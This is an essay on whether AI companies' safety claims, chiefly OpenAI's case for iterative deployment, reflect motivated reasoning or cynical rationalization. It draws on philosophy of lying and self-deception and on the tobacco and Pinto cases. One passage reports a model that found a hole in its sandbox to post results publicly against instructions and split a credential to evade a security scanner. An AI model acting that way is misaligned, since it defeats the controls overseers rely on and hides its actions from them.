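# Sincere Motivated Reasoning and Cynical Rationalization in AI Companies' Safety Claims

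## The iterative-deployment argument and the interest behind it

A wish for money or success can lie behind a respectable argument through either motivated reasoning or cynical rationalization, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. In motivated reasoning, people come to believe the conclusion they want because wanting it biases how they search for and weigh evidence, usually without their noticing. People who rationalize cynically make a choice on other grounds, then justify it to others with a respectable reason they don't believe themselves.

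The distinction between sincere motivated reasoning and cynical rationalization is relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI models, especially OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI holds that the safe way to develop AI is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to users and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI also earns revenue from these releases.

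A company may say that releasing its new model is the safe course when the release also makes it money. Whether the company believes this doesn't determine whether it is true, but it may affect how far outsiders should rely on the company's word and what they can fairly blame it for when a release goes badly.

### Three kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a company's statement that a product, a method or a promise about future conduct keeps risk acceptably low. Each kind of claim needs different evidence, and a company can be right about one and wrong about another.

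OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra was released, contains a typical set of product claims. OpenAI wrote that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (roughly, more inclined to stay within what people had authorized it to do), harder to trick into breaking its safety rules, and safer in handling risky requests. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also disclosed bad news. Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Its written reasoning had also become less reliable for monitoring it.

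Outsiders with access to a model can check only part of such a claim. They can measure whether the model is safer than the last one, but whether it is safe enough to release is a judgement. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI judged that its models so far had been "safe to deploy" in the areas it tracked, because they were too weak to do severe harm there. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will make them correctly.

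In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that on its view of AI progress "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." This claim is about a whole policy, so no test of a single model could settle it. One would have to know how safe AI would be today if developers had released their models more slowly, or only to testers, and nobody can rerun the past seven years.

Claims about conduct are promises about the future, so only later behaviour can bear them out. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, it "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment." Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed." Neither passage specifies how large a shift, or how great a need, would trigger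 the change, which leaves the company plenty of discretion.

The method claim matters most in public argument. Anyone who accepts it will see a release as a contribution to safety rather than a risk that needs an excuse.

### The argument, premise by premise

OpenAI has spread its case for iterative deployment over several texts. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. AI progress is continuous. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI glosses as AI systems generally smarter than humans, will not arrive in one leap. The first AGI will be a point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
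2. Theory and laboratory tests cannot foresee everything a model will do in real use. In 2023 OpenAI observed that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. In 2026 it wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."
3. Early failures are small, and their lessons carry over. Learning from weak systems while the stakes are fairly low spares developers a situation in which they have one chance to get a powerful system right.
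4. Society needs time to adapt. People, policymakers and institutions must see what the systems do before they can adjust the economy and write sensible rules.
5. Therefore developers should release successive models in steps and learn from each.

The third premise depends on the first. A failure in this year's model is good evidence about next year's if each model resembles the one before, but it may not apply if abilities jump. OpenAI partly conceded this in 2025, when it wrote that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The fourth premise is independent, since legislators might need a gradual introduction to AI even if engineers learned nothing from it.

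The conclusion leaves open how many people should get a model, and how soon. A "step" can mean release to a few dozen supervised employees or to every paying customer. OpenAI's 2025 text allows for narrow steps. If risks grow too large, the company might deploy only in constrained settings, limit access to trusted users, or release tools that an AI has developed without releasing the AI itself.

The company's most detailed example of learning from use comes from limited internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that staff were using under monitoring. During one internal evaluation, they told it to post its results only to the company's Slack chat. The model instead followed a conflicting instruction in the task's public materials. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox meant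 to cut it off from outside systems, then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, the model split an access credential into two disguised pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment." The episode is good evidence that tests miss problems. But OpenAI learned this before any customer had the model, so the case supports supervised trial use much more directly than it supports wide release.

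### From GPT-2 to the 2025 restatement

The practice of releasing models in steps is older than most of the argument for it. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word from the text of eight million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released a much smaller version instead, called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

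In an update that May, OpenAI named the procedure "staged release." It would publish successively larger versions, so that people had time to study each one and the company could evaluate the effects before releasing the next. It released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security research. In August, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reviewed the experience. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the report recorded no malicious use of the versions then available and noted that five other groups had already reproduced the full model. OpenAI published the full model some months later. The absence of recorded misuse is hard to interpret, because caution may have averted the danger or the danger may never have been large.

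In 2019 OpenAI worried about what malicious people might do with one model. By 2023, with ChatGPT on the market, its argument covered the whole transition to AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a gradual transition would go better than a sudden one. It added that more use of AI would generally do good and that OpenAI wanted to promote such use. That December, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) credited OpenAI's practical experience of iterative deployment with improvements to its safety procedures.

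In the 2025 text, OpenAI also reinterpreted its handling of GPT-2 by contrasting two views of how AGI might arrive. If it arrives suddenly, developers can only practice for it by treating present systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI wrote that it had approached GPT-2 this way. It had since adopted the view that progress is continuous, so developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now justified deploying models by a procedure that had delayed the full version of GPT-2 in 2019.

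### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, disputed this account within days. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he praised most of the post. But he said OpenAI's incremental release of GPT-2, with lessons shared at each step, was fully consistent with what the company later called iterative deployment. He also said that none of the caution was based on the idea that AGI would come suddenly.

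Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. If a company remembers its past caution as the result of outdated theory, people who urge caution now will look like alarmists, and they will have to show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger or the company will "just keep shipping." He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

The record from 2019 supports him on the motive. The February announcement discusses misuse at length and doesn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. The record on the procedure is less clear. In February OpenAI announced one small release and a later discussion. The plan for a series of larger releases appeared only in May, when, as MIT Technology Review put it at the time, the company "revised its stance." The February post also gives OpenAI's version some support, since it presented the decision partly as practice, a case study for a time when the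 AI field would need rules about what to publish. But a company can practise for stronger systems without expecting them to arrive overnight.

OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from *Fortune*, which published Nolan's report, and Brundage declined to add to his remarks. This leaves the post itself as the source for the company's side. OpenAI ends it by admitting that its expectations about progress may be wrong and inviting disagreement.

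### What release brings in

A release brings a company revenue, users, a record of what those users do, and investors who expect more of the same. Anthropic's stakes are easier to document because the company has gone public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a stock-market listing. The filing lists revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). The Claude models are the main source of that revenue, as WKNO noted in *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026).

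Anthropic's growth continued into the autumn. Its revised prospectus showed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options. Shares began trading on 19 November. The seven founders hold about a tenth of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, as The Paypers reported in *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

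US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not of half-year or quarterly results, and a projected run rate is not an accounting figure. But Anthropic is legally responsible for what it files, so these numbers are more reliable than any available for OpenAI.

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its own registration, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), and it may list in 2027. Until it files openly, most figures come from the press:

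- For 2025, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relayed a *Financial Times* report of $34 billion in spending against $13 billion in revenue.
- For the end of November 2026, unnamed people put annualized revenue at $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. This comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said on the record that the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September.
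- For 2026 as a whole, unnamed sources expect OpenAI to use up $45 billion in cash, and they report that it forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027, as CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relayed from the news site The Information.

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest financing, and the *Journal* article shows how closely investors' hopes follow releases. Sales surged after the launch of GPT-6 in September, then stalled, in large part because GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut. Anthropic likewise tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. OpenAI has also promised to spend about $750 billion on computing capacity by the end of the decade, and Anthropic has promised $895 billion. With obligations of that size, delaying a model for more safety work is expensive.

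The value of usage data is harder to judge. OpenAI tested Astra's safety partly on difficult requests that real users had sent to its products, so the safety benefit of release is real. But in 2025 the company also wrote that it wanted to learn from real-world use how to make its reasoning models "useful and safe," and a record of what users ask for can help with either aim.

OpenAI itself once described the conflict of interest. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it cited two safeguards: a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to remove the incentive to chase unlimited profit and deploy something catastrophically dangerous, and a governing nonprofit that could override commercial interests.

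### Two readings of the overlap

The safety argument and the commercial interest both favor release, and on a cynical reading the argument was made to justify the profitable choice. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime industry critic, told *Fortune* that the 2025 post felt like "marketing" and gave OpenAI "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world." Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had the milder impression that the company was preparing justifications for future actions that might not match its earlier standards. The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, said only that learning from hands-on use "aligns well with their commercial strategy." The history gives the cynical reading some support, since OpenAI's case for release broadened as release became more profitable.

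The sincere reading is that the people who make the argument believe it. They can point out that OpenAI began releasing in steps with GPT-2, a model it was not selling, and that its tests do miss failures that are then found in use. They can also cite statements that fit poorly with a sales campaign. Three days after the release of Astra, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

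A cynic could reply that alarm can advertise a product's power. In 2019 some critics called OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 a publicity stunt, so the company has been accused of insincerity both for holding a model back and for releasing models. The sincere reading is also compatible with financial influence. People at OpenAI may honestly believe that releasing models makes AI safer, and may have come to believe it more easily because their company depends on releases for its income.

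## Lying, self-deception, indifference and honest error

Asking whether a safety claim is sincere or cynical means asking both whether the speaker believes it and whether they formed that belief with care. An executive can sincerely believe that a release is safe after weighing the evidence or after avoiding it.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, distinguished two "virtues of truth", Accuracy and Sincerity. He used the phrase for the qualities people show in wanting to know the truth, finding it out and telling it to others. Colin McGinn, in his review for The New York Review of Books, describes Accuracy as the disposition to get the best evidence one reasonably can, weigh it impartially and stay open to contrary evidence. Wishful thinking and laziness are both failures of Accuracy. Sincerity means saying what one really believes.

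A person can have either virtue without the other. McGinn imagines a cigarette executive who knows exactly how harmful his product is and won't admit it. The executive might instead sincerely believe that cigarettes are harmless, because he has ignored the best evidence. Customers can't rely on his word in either case, but for different reasons.

McGinn also argues, against Williams, that we can only have a duty to respect the evidence, because evidence is our only route to the truth. Someone who respects the evidence and still ends up with a false belief has done nothing wrong, and someone who irrationally expects to win the lottery earns no credit for that belief if they win. If he is right, we can't tell whether the people who called a release safe were careful from whether it led to a disaster.

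### Saying what one does not believe

Under the most widely accepted definition, lying is telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out that a lie can therefore be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be there. The prisoner lied because he believed his statement was false. A politician who wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying if he believes it.Proving that a safety claim was false therefore does not prove that anyone lied.

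Philosophers disagree about whether people can lie when they have no opinion on whether what they say is true. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, holds that a liar must either believe the statement false or not believe it true. Under this definition, unlike the traditional one, someone who assures customers that a model is safe without having any view on the matter could be lying.

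People can also deceive with true statements. If Mary went out with her former boyfriend last night and John asks whether she has seen him this week, she can mislead John by truthfully answering that her former boyfriend has been ill for a fortnight. *Lying vs misleading* describes this as saying something true that causes the listener to infer something false. Safety reports offer many chances to mislead in this way. OpenAI's favourable comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor could have misled readers if the company had left out the model's "Critical" cyber rating.

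Williams rejected the view, found in some moral traditions, that misleading is much less serious than lying. According to the review of *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argued that anyone who relies on what a speaker said inevitably relies on more than the literal words, so a speaker who exploits this betrays the same trust a liar does.

Cynical rationalization is harder to classify because it concerns reasons. "We are releasing this model because release makes AI safer" claims both that release makes AI safer and that this is why the company is releasing the model. A cynic in the full sense believes neither claim. But someone might believe the first and know that the second is false, because the company made the decision based on a sales forecast before anyone mentioned safety. That person is still in bad faith about the reason, even though he accepts the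 argument and it may be a good one.

### Not caring whether it is true

Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* defines bullshit as talk by someone who is indifferent to whether what he says is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth, if only to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose. What he says may turn out to be correct, but he hides that he doesn't care whether it is. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the audience to think him a patriot and isn't trying to change their beliefs about American history.

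Careful wording is not evidence that a speaker cares about the truth. Frankfurt found some of the purest cases of indifference to truth in advertising and public relations, where skilled people use polls and market research to get every word right.

Harry Frankfurt thought that bullshit is unavoidable whenever people have to talk about what they don't know. AI companies are often close to that position. Investors, customers and legislators ask whether releasing models makes AI safer overall, and nobody can be sure. But a company can answer sincerely by saying that it isn't sure, as OpenAI partly did in 2025. The demand for an answer might therefore lead companies to bullshit, but it doesn't force them to.

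### Believing what one should not

An honest error is a false belief that someone holds despite taking proper care with the evidence they could get. An error is careless if the person didn't look hard enough, though their wishes didn't influence what they believed. The remaining states all involve a motive.

Wilful ignorance is deliberately avoiding information because one suspects it would be unwelcome. The philosopher Richard Holton describes a person who readily admits that she ignores certain data because it would undermine a belief she cherishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that Holton would not call her self-deceived because she makes no mistake about herself, whereas a self-deceived person would deny that she was ignoring anything.

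Motivated reasoning works on evidence that the person does look at. It can lead to a belief that is true or that the evidence happens to support. It can also lead to self-deception, in which the person forms or keeps a belief against her evidence because she wants it to be true. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a business owner who, despite seeing signs that her firm will fail, maintains that things are picking up and takes out a loan on that basis.

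How people deceive themselves has long been disputed. The American philosopher Donald Davidson modelled self-deception on deceiving another person. *Self-Deception*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, illustrates his view with a husband who knows, or strongly suspects, that his wife is unfaithful. He believes that she is, or at least that he ought rationally to believe it, and he does something in order to come to believe that she is faithful. For a time he holds both beliefs.

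The account has to explain how someone could believe a thing and its opposite, and how a trick could work on the person playing it. Davidson answered that the mind is not wholly integrated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he distinguished believing two contradictory things from believing a contradiction. The husband can believe that his wife is unfaithful and also that she is faithful, as long as he never puts the two beliefs together.

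Alfred Mele thinks that none of this is necessary. Mele, in *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, holds that people deceive themselves when they acquire a false belief in a suitably biased way. He has also set out conditions that are enough, taken together, for self-deception:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats the relevant data in a way biased by motivation.
3. That treatment causes the belief in the ordinary way, without some freak chain of events.
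4. The data she has favour the opposite belief.
5. She consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the opposite is true.
6. She reaches the belief by critical reflection, and wrongly thinks that she conducted it properly.

He added the last two in reply to critics, some of whom had complained that his self-deceivers seemed too comfortable, whereas real ones show signs of strain. A student who insists she is doing well in biology may avoid her test results and hurry away from her teacher. Davidson's supporters take such behaviour as a sign that she knows the truth, but Mele says a suspicion is enough to explain it.

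Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes the middle position that people deceive themselves through intentional actions, but without intending to deceive themselves. For example, a manager may deliberately look for every flaw in an unwelcome report, and may think of this as rigour.

The dispute determines what a critic must prove to show that an AI company's executives deceived themselves. On Davidson's account, the critic must show that the executives at some point recognized the unwelcome truth and then worked to stop believing it. That comes close to accusing them of bad faith, because they did the deceiving themselves. On Mele's account, the critic need only show that they had good evidence of danger and handled it unevenly, for example by questioning every bad result and no good one, even if they never recognized the truth. The accounts also lead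 to different disputes about blame. Davidson's self-deceivers chose to deceive themselves. Mele thinks that people can often resist such biases when the matter is important to them, but the philosopher Neil Levy doubts that they usually notice enough to try.

Mele's account fits commercial influence better, because money can affect how people read evidence without their planning what to believe. But it needs two changes to handle claims about risk. *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception* (Lynch, 2012) suggests the first by describing self-deceivers as having an unwarranted degree of conviction. A developer whose evidence supports a one-in-ten chance of serious harm, but who has persuaded herself that the chance is one in a thousand, has deceived herself even if she never thinks that harm is impossible.

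The second change is to drop the requirement that the belief be false. Even when a risk is high, the harm may not happen, so outsiders may never learn whether the claim "the risk was low" was true. But they can sometimes learn what evidence the company had and how the company treated it.

### The shipowner

*The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William Clifford, contains the best-known case of a sincere belief that its holder had no right to. Clifford imagined a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. These doubts make the shipowner unhappy, and an overhaul would be expensive.

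The shipowner gets rid of his doubts by telling himself that the ship has come home from many voyages and that Providence will surely protect so many families. He also puts aside ungenerous suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he has "a sincere and comfortable conviction" that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

The owner has Sincerity but lacks Accuracy. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, because the owner had no right to believe what he did on the evidence before him.

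It is less clear whether the shipowner deceived himself in Davidson's way or in Mele's. Clifford writes that he "knowingly and willingly" worked himself into his state of mind, which sounds like Davidson. But none of the steps in the story requires a plan, and an owner could take each of them while thinking himself sensible and fair-minded. If so, Clifford loses part of his case for blame, since the owner didn't set out to silence his doubts. Clifford can still point out that other people's lives depended on the belief and that the owner had been given good reason to inspect the ship.

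The owner's first argument is worth considering fairly because AI developers use a similar one. Past voyages are evidence that a ship is sound, but they also wear it out. Similarly, a run of releases without disaster is some evidence that the next model will be safe, as long as it resembles the earlier ones. The owner went wrong by stopping at the reassuring evidence when looking further would have cost him money.

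Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all, and made this voyage and many others safely. He says this would reduce the owner's guilt "not one jot." The man would not be innocent, only "not found out." Clifford is right about the belief, because the safe arrival is evidence about the ship, and the owner reasoned just as badly as before. But many people will find his judgment of the owner's guilt too severe, since we usually blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home.

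Mele would have to describe the two stories differently, because the owner's belief in the second is true and so fails Mele's first condition for self-deception, even though the owner went through exactly the same process. This is a good reason not to require a false belief in the definition when judging how far to trust a company's confidence.

Clifford considers the objection that the shipowner was wrong only in how he acted, because he could have had the ship examined however certain he was. Clifford agrees that people always have this choice, and that strong conviction doesn't excuse them from inquiry. But he adds that someone who holds a belief, or even wishes to hold it, can't investigate it as fairly as someone who is really in doubt.

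Clifford's "The Ethics of Belief" concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876* traces the controversy this rule provoked, from Matthew Arnold's sharp criticism to William James's reply in "The Will to Believe" twenty years later.

Clifford allowed people more freedom in action than in belief. He wrote that we often have a duty to act on probabilities, even when the evidence does not yet justify belief, because we get better evidence by acting and watching the results. Defenders of iterative deployment could cite this principle, but it covers only people who admit their uncertainty when they act. It would have allowed Clifford's shipowner to make a trial voyage with a crew who understood the danger, but not to tell the emigrants that the ship was safe.

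### One manager, several states of mind

A hypothetical manager decides when an AI company releases its models. A new model has passed the company's standard tests, but an engineer reports that it bypassed the limits on its internet access in a separate trial. The launch is two weeks away and investors are expecting it. The manager eventually writes publicly, "We have tested this model carefully and believe it is safe to release."

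In the first version, she reads the report, asks two teams to reproduce the failure and brings in an outside expert, but nobody can make it happen again. She believes her sentence when she publishes it, so when the model gets round the limits in a customer's system a month later, her error is an honest one.

Now suppose the failure did happen again in the repeat trials, and she concluded the model was unsafe. If she publishes the same sentence, she is lying, even if the model never causes any trouble. If she instead writes that the model "passed every one of our standard tests", she is telling the truth but misleading her readers, who don't know that the standard tests leave out the trial the model failed.

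Suppose instead that she never opened the report. The communications team drafted the sentence, and she approved it because launch announcements contain sentences like that. She would have approved it whatever the report said, which makes it bullshit in Frankfurt's sense whether or not the model is safe.

Or suppose she heard that a report was coming, guessed it was bad, and asked the engineer to hold it until after the launch. Then she is wilfully ignorant. She can truthfully say she has seen no evidence of a problem, because she arranged not to see any.

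The hardest case is the one in which she reads everything but wants the launch to go ahead. She accepts the good results at a glance and sends the bad one back to be repeated under new conditions, each time with a plausible technical reason. When the model finally passes a trial, she decides that the earlier failure was a fault in the test equipment. This is motivated reasoning, and if the evidence really was balanced, that may be all it is. If the model failed in nine trials out of ten, she has deceived herself, on an account like Mele's. Davidson would ask whether she had understood what the nine failures meant and had set about changing her own mind. Quietly keeping the model off her own team's computers would suggest that she had understood, but it wouldn't prove it, since an uneasy suspicion could lead her to do the same.

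According to Mele, wishes affect some beliefs and not others because people demand more evidence for a conclusion when being wrong about it would hurt them more. A needless delay would hurt the manager immediately, in front of colleagues, while a bad release might mainly harm strangers. If her standing depended on how many faults turned up after launch, she might want the launch just as much but read the report more carefully.

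The published sentence is the same in every variation except the misleading one, so a reader can't tell her state of mind from it. The useful evidence is inside the company: when she received the report, how often she ordered repeats, and whether she ever asked anyone to repeat a good result.

### Tobacco and the Pinto

Such inside evidence sometimes comes out, usually because of a lawsuit. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler relied heavily on the major American cigarette companies' own papers in finding that they had deceived the public about smoking for about half a century. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the medical literature and reported that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the companies ran the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement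 in hundreds of newspapers, saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The contrast is damning, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone lied. To call a statement a lie, one has to know what the person who made it believed, and Teague did not write the advertisement and Yeaman was not one of the seven witnesses. But internal knowledge was so extensive and so widely shared among senior people, and the denials went on for so many years, that innocent explanations were hard to accept, and Kessler concluded that the executives knew.

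The tobacco companies also used subtler methods than denial. For decades they said that the case against smoking was not proven, and an internal Brown & Williamson document from 1969 described doubt as the company's product. A statement that scientists need more research is nearly always true, but it misleads when people who privately accept the evidence make it to customers who will take it as reassurance.

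The Ford Pinto case looks similar at first. The Pinto, a small car that Ford began selling in 1970, had a fuel tank behind the rear axle that could rupture and catch fire when hit from behind. Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars in 1978, after a public scandal. Dennis Gioia, who was Ford's recall coordinator when the first reports came in a few years earlier, had not pressed for a recall. He later became a professor of management and tried to explain why he hadn't in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992).

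Gioia had joined Ford as a critic of business who hoped to change it from within. He managed many safety files at once and learned to look for problems that occurred often and had a traceable cause. The Pinto fires were few, and no part had failed in the usual sense. He saw a burnt-out Pinto, was troubled by it, and raised the matter with his colleagues. They voted against a recall, and so did he. He owned a Pinto and sold it to his sister. He later thought he had been following "scripts", mental routines people use to recognize a familiar situation and decide what to do about it. The fires didn't fit the script for a recall, so he didn't see them as an ethical problem.

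Gioia wrote this many years afterwards, and people often remember their own conduct too favorably. But he doesn't use his account to clear himself, since he had come to believe that Ford should have recalled the car. And few people would sell their sister a car that they secretly thought was a firetrap. If the account is accurate, he wasn't lying or indifferent. It isn't obvious that he engaged in motivated reasoning either. He describes himself as overloaded and following the habits of his job, which would make this a careless error, or perhaps one that his training made very easy to make. The case is a reason not to assume that a false belief convenient to the company must have come from a wish to serve it.

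Matthew Lee and David Ermann questioned the popular account of the Ford Pinto in *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (1999). In that account, which the magazine *Mother Jones* made famous in 1977, Ford's managers knew that the car was dangerous and calculated that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair. Ford prepared the calculation for federal regulators who were considering a new safety rule, and took the value for a human life from the regulators' own figures. The calculation dealt with fires after rollovers in cars and light trucks generally, and did not record a decision about the Pinto's fuel tank.

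Lee and Ermann argue that no group of managers chose to sell a car they knew to be defective. Engineers worked to standards that were normal in the industry, and people in different departments saw different parts of the problem. This doesn't make the car safe or Ford blameless, but it shows how readily outsiders take a bad result and a cold-looking document as proof of a cynical choice. The tobacco papers do support a conclusion of cynicism, because they concern what the companies were denying in public, while the Ford memo was about something else.

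### When there is no single state of mind

People don't always stay in one of these states. A founder may feel certain that a release is safe while addressing investors, and much less certain the next morning with safety researchers. She isn't necessarily lying to either group, since some philosophers think that self-deceived people's degrees of belief rise and fall. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Chan and Rowbottom, a husband's trust in his wife drops sharply when he meets evidence that threatens it. His despair reminds him how much he wants her to be faithful, so he turns his attention to signs of her love, and his confidence rises back above what the evidence supports. The founder's confidence may change in the same way, depending on which evidence each audience brings to mind.

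If so, she might be sincere on both occasions. But she would be deceiving the investors if she remembered her doubts while she spoke and left them out because they would hurt the share price. She may not be certain which it was. As Frankfurt points out, nothing shows that the truth about oneself is the easiest to know. Her actions are often better evidence than what she says about herself, for example whether she lets the safety researchers' doubts change the launch plan.

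Companies add a further difficulty because their members can be in different states of mind about the same claim. Suppose a company publishes a safety claim on its website. The researcher who ran the tests doubts it, but her manager has reasoned his way into believing it. The writer who drafted it never considered whether it was true, and the chief executive believes it because everything she saw supported it. None of them has lied in the traditional sense, though together they cover most of the states described above.

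A company's belief can mean what most of its members think, or a view that the company holds as a body. According to the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, whatever they think privately. In this sense, a board can believe that a product is safe even though several directors have doubts. It can also deceive itself if its shared aims lead it to set aside evidence it has.

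This way of speaking is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company lied. The appeals court that upheld the main findings against the tobacco companies in 2009 doubted that a company's intent could be established by combining what different employees knew and said, and looked instead at the evidence about individual executives. The same caution applies outside court. If a researcher knew of a danger and the chief executive announced that there was none, the company had the knowledge and made the false statement, but whether anyone lied depends on what the chief executive had been told and whether she had deliberately avoided finding out.

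## How a financial interest changes what people believe

The manager who has a test repeated after a bad result but accepts a good result at a glance is hypothetical. Psychologists and economists have studied whether real people reason this way without noticing, and whether money is enough to make them do it. Early researchers assumed that people often believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s, critics replied that every experiment cited as evidence for this could be explained without assuming that people's wishes affected their beliefs. For example, a student who fails a test and calls it unfair may be protecting her pride, but if she did well on every earlier test, she also has good reason to doubt this one.

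The social psychologist Ziva Kunda thought the dispute over whether people's wishes affect their beliefs had lasted because nobody had explained how they could. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposed a mechanism that most later work has built on.

### From a wish to a belief

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. She argued that people with a directional goal still reason. They try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade an impartial observer, but their preference influences what they include in the case.

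A financial interest influences what people remember. In an experiment by Kunda and two colleagues, participants who were led to think introversion was desirable recalled more of their own introverted behaviour, and did so faster, than participants who thought extraversion was desirable. They didn't have to invent anything, because most people have been both shy and sociable at some time. An honest search of memory that stops early can therefore support either view.

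A financial interest also influences which standards people apply. In a well-known puzzle, a witness to a hit-and-run says the taxi was green, and people estimate the probability that the witness is right. They usually ignore how many of the city's taxis are green. But people asked to answer as the green taxi company's lawyer correctly took the proportion into account, and gave much lower estimates when green taxis were rare. The imagined client gave them a reason to look for a rule that most people overlook, though Kunda conceded that they may just have thought harder.

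Finally, people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. Kunda and a colleague gave heavy and light coffee drinkers a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In some versions caffeine made the disease worse, and in others it slowed the disease down. When the result implied that their own coffee habits were the less healthy ones, readers listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. But they could still tell the study's stronger features from its weaker ones.

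People believe only what they can justify to themselves. For example, when extraverts learned that introversion was an advantage, they described themselves as less extraverted than before, but still as extraverts. People often have to accept conclusions they dislike because they can't find a good enough argument against them. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe how people think they are objective because they have reasons for their beliefs, without noticing that they would have found different reasons if they had wanted a different conclusion.

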